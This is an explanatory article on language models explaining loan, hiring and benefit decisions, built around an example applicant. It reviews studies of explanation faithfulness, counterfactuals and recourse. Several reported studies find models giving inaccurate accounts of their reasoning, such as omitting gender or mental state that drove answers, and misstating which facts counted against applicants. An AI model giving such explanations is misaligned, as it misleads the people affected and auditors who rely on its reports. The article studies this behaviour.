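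In the main stage of training, the program generates several complete responses to each application. A response scores 1 if its decision matches the lender's actual decision and 0 otherwise. The program then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If six of eight responses match, the average is 0.75, so each matching response has an advantage (its score minus the average) of 0.25 and each of the others has −0.75. A later stage trains a separate set of parameters for letters to consumers, rewarding polite wording and text simple enough for an American eighth-grader.

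LEXMA's decisions matched the lender's in 84.5 per cent of test cases when it wrote explanations for experts, compared with 63.9 per cent for GPT-5. The lender approved about 75 per cent of the applications in the full data, so if the test cases had a similar mix, GPT-5 matched the lender less often than a program that approved everyone would have. Three experienced loan professionals and 108 online participants compared LEXMA's explanations with those of the same model before training. Both groups preferred LEXMA's, which the professionals found more relevant to risk and the online participants found clearer and easier to act on.

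Neither accuracy nor these ratings measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanation gives the model's real reasons. Training rewards every word in a successful response, so an explanation that accompanied a correct decision gets the same credit as one that led to it. The model can also base its decision directly on the application and its private reasoning, without using the explanation. Researchers could test whether the decision depends on the explanation by editing the explanation, for example replacing "high debts" with "low debts", and seeing whether the decision changes.

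Cheng and colleagues also want experts and consumers to receive explanations of one stable decision rule. But on the same test cases, the model was right 82.5 per cent of the time when it wrote for consumers, two percentage points less than when it wrote for experts. It must therefore have decided at least 2 per cent of the applications differently depending on the reader. If Ana's application was one of them, the loan officer could be told why the model approved it while Ana was told why the model refused it.

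### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

A counterfactual is easier to check than a reason, because the bank can enter the changed figures and see what the model decides.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven openly available models to rewrite their input so that their answer would change, then gave each model its rewritten version in a new conversation. The table shows how often five of the models then gave the intended answer. The first task included decisions about loans and medical treatment.

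| Model | Decisions about people (%) | Predicting income (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 90 | 67 | 13 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 84 | 53 | 0 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen, 32 billion | 84 | 34 | 3 |

In one example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had to change a mathematics question about the weight of a box so that the answer would be 25 pounds. The correct answer to its new question was 22, and when the researchers asked the model this question, it answered 26.

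The result also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the model's context. On the income task, Llama 3.3's success rate rose from 67 to 99 per cent when the context included its first answer and the request for a counterfactual. A loan officer who checked Ana's counterfactual in the same chat could therefore get a reassuring result that would not hold for a new application.

A counterfactual can also be correct but useless because it describes a much larger change than was needed. "With an income of 200 thousand and no debts, you would have been approved" is probably true of any lender. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how far language models' counterfactuals overshoot the smallest change that would have worked. To find that change, they ran each of seven models on every possible case in simplified datasets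 on income, house prices and heart disease, which had between 1,600 and 1,936 cases each. This showed them exactly where each model's decisions changed.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave one that worked, but on the heart disease data its answers overshot by, on average, half the distance between the most different possible patients. When asked what would make a house worth more than 1.5 million dollars, in 46 per cent of cases it described the largest possible house in the data. Across all models and datasets, only about 3 per cent of answers were the smallest change that worked.

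When the researchers then asked explicitly for the smallest change, the models changed too little. On the income data, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the smallest working change in more than 32 per cent of cases on any dataset. Unstable decisions do not explain the failures, because when the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. In Ana's case, the first request might produce advice to clear all her debts, and the second might produce advice to pay off 200 euros, after which she would be refused again.

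Newer evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often produced edits to the input that changed their decisions, and that these edits increasingly targeted the evidence people would pick out. Prompting that guided the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human judgement, but less likely to change the decision. A bank that chose its prompt by how convincing the letters looked could therefore choose the less faithful one.

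The bank could find the true answer for Ana as Mayne and Kearns's team did, by running the model instead of relying on its guess. It would try different debts while keeping her other figures fixed. With forty inputs it could not try every combination, but it could test each change before recommending it.

### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentioned

Researchers can change parts of the input and measure how the output changes, instead of asking the model for a counterfactual. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP use the same idea to score individual parts. For text, single words are often too small a unit to be useful. Separate scores for "twelve", "thousand" and "owes" mean little to Ana.

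In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure faithfulness at the level of whole concepts, such as a candidate's age or a patient's symptoms. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers run the original and altered questions 50 times each and measure how much the model's answers shift. They also count how often its explanations present each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so it is high when the explanations mostly mention the concepts that affect the answers.

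In the researchers' opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man with a 26-year-old woman for a job as a nurse and preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations cited skills or character 85 per cent of the time, age 62 per cent and gender never. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. A rejected man who received one of these explanations would have been told about his problem-solving skills but not that his gender had affected the decision.

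Matton and colleagues then tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Faithfulness on bias questions | Faithfulness on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The samples were small and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answers more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it when explaining them, and always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

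Some omissions came from safety training. One question described a rich man and a low-income man and asked which was incompetent. All three models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, yet both GPT models often picked one of the men. Declining was sensible, but the references to wealth had apparently helped trigger the refusals, so the GPT models' explanation was incomplete.

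This approach would suit an auditor at Ana's bank, who could change one fact across many applications and compare its effect with the reasons given in the letters. But it relies on another language model to rewrite the questions, and that model sometimes makes mistakes. It can also miss the effects of correlated concepts. If an application gives both a person's age and year of graduation, removing the age may change nothing, because the bank's model can still infer it from the year.

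### Reading the network's internal activity

All of these tests examine only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside it. When a model processes Ana's application, each of its units, or neurons, takes some value. Researchers look for the inputs that make a neuron active, then change its value to see whether the output changes as expected. This could in principle reveal a cause that the model's text omits. Young cites research suggesting that a model's internal activity can contain information, missing from its written reasoning, about whether its answer is correct.

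Deep networks remain opaque for now, however. Atakishiyev and colleagues say that work on understanding language models is still at an early stage. Even if researchers could clearly explain single neurons, they would have to work out how millions of them together produced the decision to refuse Ana.

Some researchers train models to report their internal information in ordinary text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues cite evidence that such training makes the reports more accurate, and suggest it might also make explanations more faithful.

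Such a report would be much easier for Ana to read than a list of neurons, but it too may be plausible without being faithful, so someone has to test it against the model's behaviour. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, add that accounts of a model's insides are simplified substitutes for it. These accounts often use the researcher's concepts, which readers may mistake for the model's own. If a report described Ana as "unreliable", the word might be a loose summary of a pattern that also covers people who have recently moved house.

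### What the bank could tell Ana

A bank that rents a language model from its developer usually sees only the text it sends and receives, so it cannot inspect the model's internal activity as it processes Ana's application. Ana has even less access. For now, these methods mainly help developers and the auditors they give access to.

Pafla and colleagues use an invented clinic to illustrate what people affected by a decision need. The clinic decides which patients with chest pain to send quickly to a heart specialist. At first it uses a score that adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and subtracts 1 point if there is clearly another cause. Patients with at least 2 points go to the specialist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. When the troponin result comes back high, the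 total rises to 2.5, and anyone can see why the decision changed. The clinic then switches to a chatbot. A doctor asks what would happen if the troponin were normal and everything else stayed the same, and the chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture. The answer sounds reasonable but contains no claim that the doctor could check.

Ana's bank can get a firmer answer by rerunning the model than by asking it for its reasons. Each run should use a new conversation and the original instructions. The bank should repeat the test because the same application may not always get the same decision. It could then write: "We ran your application 100 times with debts of 10 thousand and no other changes, and the model approved it 97 times." That statement would be true whatever reasons the model had given. The bank should also run her original application 100 times, because she would have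 good grounds to object if the model had approved that one 40 times.

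## Language models that explain another system's decision

Ana's bank could let its four-question tree decide and use a language model only to write the letter explaining the decision. The model's reasons would then not matter, because anyone with the tree could check the letter against it. But the letter might still be wrong, or it might be accurate but not help Ana get a loan.

The quality of the letter depends partly on what the bank puts in the prompt. If the prompt contains only Ana's figures and the word "refused", the reason in the letter will be a guess. SHAP scores show how much each input counted for or against her, but not the tree's limits. The tree's rules include the limits, but the model must still work out how they combine in her case. The bank could instead work this out with an ordinary program and put the result in the prompt.

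### Turning SHAP scores into prose

Few applicants would understand what a SHAP value of 0.135 means. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn such values into short narratives. They asked 68 people to play a bank employee and answer four questions about credit decisions, once using a narrative and once using a SHAP chart.

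| Question | Correct with narrative (%) | Correct with chart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reason for the assessment? | 83.8 | 33.8 |
| How would changing two inputs probably affect the decision? | 64.7 | 48.5 |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Would you grant the credit? (correct if the model agreed) | 44.1 | 44.1 |

The prompt required GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary, which probably made the first question much easier. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may come from the cases. The second question is closest to what Ana would ask, and more than a third of the answers to it were wrong even with a narrative.

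In another survey by the same team, members of the public found the narratives convincing 93 per cent of the time. The narratives can still contain mistakes. In the paper's example of a refused loan applicant, GPT-4 wrote that he lived in his own house, although he rented.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often such mistakes occur. They trained random forests on data about German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law students. Five language models wrote explanations addressed to 100 people from each dataset whom the forest had marked as likely to default, leave or fail. The prompt included the person's details and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether an input had counted for or against the person 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2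 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

In 86 per cent of these errors, the language model presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a plausible falsehood. For example, having no checking account sounds like a weakness, but it counted in favour of some German borrowers. GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness every time. Two other models told students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties.

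Such errors could hide faults in the model that made the decision. For example, a language model that adjusted its account to fit common sense would not mention that the bank's kernel machine would approve Ana on a much lower income.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employee data, GPT-4o mini correctly described the direction of the most important input for 70 per cent of men but only 37 per cent of women. It usually misinterpreted one to five years' work experience, which more of the women had. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants that race or gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12 per cent of white applicants. Because the letters were limited to 250 words, these assurances left non-white applicants with less information about their own cases. When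 the researchers left race and gender out of the prompt, the assurances almost disappeared.

A bank can check letters for errors of this kind. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a second language model extracts each input's value, direction and rank from the narrative. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends corrections to the model that wrote the narrative. Checking models can also make mistakes. In *Explingo* (2024), comparative words such as "larger" led a grading model to score narratives incorrectly.

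### Whether the prose helps its readers

An accurate narrative may raise its readers' confidence without improving their judgement. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this on forecasts of a household's electricity use, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. Adding a well-written narrative to the figures did not significantly improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks.

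In one task, the stand-in readers estimated how far each forecast was from the truth. They were right 45.0 per cent of the time without a narrative, 47.9 per cent with the correct one and 45.8 per cent with one written about a different week. Their confidence rose slightly with either narrative. When the researchers corrupted some of the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable, the readers recognised 30 per cent of the bad forecasts without a narrative, but only 15 per cent with one.

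Language models can already read tables of SHAP values, so prose had less room to help them than the people in the credit survey. Evidence from people also raises concern about overconfidence. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, 306 people judged loan applications with the help of an AI system. They relied on it too much even when the explanations appeared on an ordinary dashboard, and an assistant powered by a language model increased this overreliance.

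Ana cannot learn what to change from a narrative of the SHAP table, even one that matches it perfectly. The decision rules contain this information, but a language model given the rules can still give advice that fails.

### A true reason and a second refusal

In a November 2026 study, Arunkumar V gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than 100,000 dollars in net assets and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone disqualifies it. The language model Gemma-4-12B, which had the rules and the application, correctly wrote that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again for owning a home.

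Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it gives as reasons would reverse the decision. Everything else has to stay the same, including what the person is applying for, so a student who gets a different grant has not reversed the original refusal.

Because of the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive sets, there is a simple test for this: the explanation must cite at least one fact from every sufficient reason for the refusal. There are two sufficient reasons for refusing the family, its assets and its home, and they have no fact in common, so a letter that gives only one fails the test. The agency could work this out from its rules before a language model wrote anything.

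The study covers seven rule systems. Four decide whether to allow requests in computer systems, such as a request to edit a document, and three decide who is eligible for American food assistance, public housing or student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several sufficient reasons, giving just one of them was almost never enough. In the seventh, all the reasons shared a fact about the person's role.

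Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 refusals. Half of the refusals were chosen because they had several reasons. The standard prompt contained the rules, the case, the decision and an instruction to write two to four sentences for an internal log. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons. A program then checked whether any change to those facts would reverse the decision.

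The table shows the percentage of explanations that were recourse-valid. The first column of figures gives the range across models, and the others give averages.

| Models | Several reasons, range (%) | Two reasons (%) | Three reasons (%) | Four or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23–70 | 59 | 33 | 12 |
| 4 open models with extended reasoning | 89–99 | 97 | 92 | 76 |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99 | 99 | 98 | 84 |

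The best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rarely failed overall, but even they left about one applicant in six without a way forward when a refusal had four or more reasons. Applicants in these cases had to change 4.5 facts on average, which is a lot for a short letter to cover. Both figures are rough because only 34 refusals had that many reasons. American lenders face a similar difficulty, because the official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender that follows this advice could leave out a reason that still blocks the applicant.

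### Why checking for truth misses the problem

A bank might check that every reason in its refusal letters is true. Arunkumar V measured how well such a check identifies recourse-valid explanations, meaning those that would get a person approved if they acted on them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For refusals with one reason, checking whether the explanation gave a true reason scored 0.93 on the small open models. For refusals with several reasons, it scored 0.49 across all the models. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37 per cent would still have left the person refused.

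Language models that judged the explanations had the same difficulty. When Arunkumar V asked three of them whether the reasons were true, they gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Some judges did much better when asked whether the person would succeed by changing the stated facts. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A bank would need exact answers for at least some cases to check whether its chosen judge was good enough.

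### Remedies for incomplete letters

Arunkumar V tried several changes to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of explanations from three small models that were recourse-valid when a refusal had several reasons.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31 | 23 | 40 |
| Tell the person what to change | 29 | 25 | 34 |
| Name every rule that caused the refusal | 55 | 84 | 79 |
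| Standard, plus the smallest change that works | 58 | 79 | 90 |
| Standard, plus every sufficient reason | 87 | over 99 | 98 |

Asking for every rule improved all 14 open models that had scored below 90 per cent, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The leading models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. The small models' explanations became longer, however, and most of them included more facts unrelated to the refusal. Asking what the person should change did not help.

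Extended reasoning raised the scores of four open models from between 40 and 77 per cent to between 89 and 99 per cent. Two of them were also told to name every rule, and scored 97 to 98 per cent. These two still failed in 10 to 16 per cent of cases with four or more reasons.

The three small models did best when given every sufficient reason. A program must first calculate those reasons from the rules, so only an organisation that can analyse its own decision system can use this method. The models scored lower when given the smallest change, partly because they sometimes presented it as advice rather than as a reason, and the measure counts only reasons.

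Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because it requires only that some change to the stated facts would work, even if the letter suggests a different one. Arunkumar V therefore had another language model list the specific changes that explanations proposed, and tested those changes against the decision rules. In this test, 13 models addressed the person directly. Their advice worked as written in 8 to 56 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, although 37 to 95 per cent were recourse-valid. The prompt asked for an explanation rather than advice, so some explanations may have proposed nothing specific. But when the prompt did ask the three small models what the person should change, their advice worked 17 to 21 per cent of the time. When the prompt also gave the smallest change that would work, this rose to 30 to 69 per cent. Arunkumar V did not run this test on explanations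 written with every reason supplied.

Readers' ratings can't replace such a test. In the mortgage study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the trained model's letters as easier to act on, but nobody checked whether an applicant who followed the advice would have got the mortgage.

### How far the results apply

The cases in Arunkumar V's study are invented combinations of facts, and the rules are simplified versions of the originals, so the study cannot show how many real refusals have several reasons. The results also depend on a language model correctly listing the reasons in each explanation. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict on recourse as the model's in 95 per cent of cases.

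Six language models, rather than real applicants, read the explanations and chose which facts to change. When they saw only one of several reasons, their choices addressed every reason in at most 4 per cent of trials. When they saw all the reasons, their choices did so in 11 to 96 per cent of trials, depending on the model. Real applicants might ask a caseworker about other obstacles, or might give up after the first letter.

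In the three benefit systems, between 45 and 86 per cent of refusals with several reasons would stand whatever the applicant did, because of facts such as citizenship. An honest letter would include this information, but the study did not measure whether language models include it.

### Checking Ana's letter

Ana's refusal under the four-question tree has two sufficient reasons, {income, debts} and {debts, years}. The bank can check any letter a language model writes explaining the refusal against these two reasons.

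| Facts the letter gives as reasons | Recourse-valid? | What happens if she changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 30 thousand | No | Her debts and short time in the job still lead to a refusal |
| Under two years in the job | No | Her income and debts still lead to a refusal |
| Debts above 10 thousand | Yes | Cutting them to 10 thousand is enough |
| Income and debts | Yes | Cutting her debts is enough, but a raise alone is not |
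| Income and years in the job | Yes | She has to change both |

The letter about income and debts is recourse-valid, but Ana could respond by seeking only a raise. The bank should therefore also test each change the letter suggests separately.

Ana's debts appear in both reasons, so a letter about debts alone is enough. If the bank also refused everyone with an unpaid court fine and Ana had one, that letter would fail in the same way as the letter to the housing applicants.

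These checks are exact because the tree distinguishes only eight groups of applicants, based on whether their income is below 30 thousand, whether their debts are above 10 thousand, and whether they have been in their job for less than two years. A program can check all eight groups and find that the tree approves everyone who owes 10 thousand or less.

With a large neural network, the bank could test one suggested change just as easily, but proving that no change to the stated facts would work can be extremely hard.

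Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules. A program could produce the most important sentence in Ana's letter without a language model: "We will approve you if you owe 10 thousand or less, whatever your income or time in your job." The language model could write the rest, but the bank would still have to check that it didn't contradict this promise.
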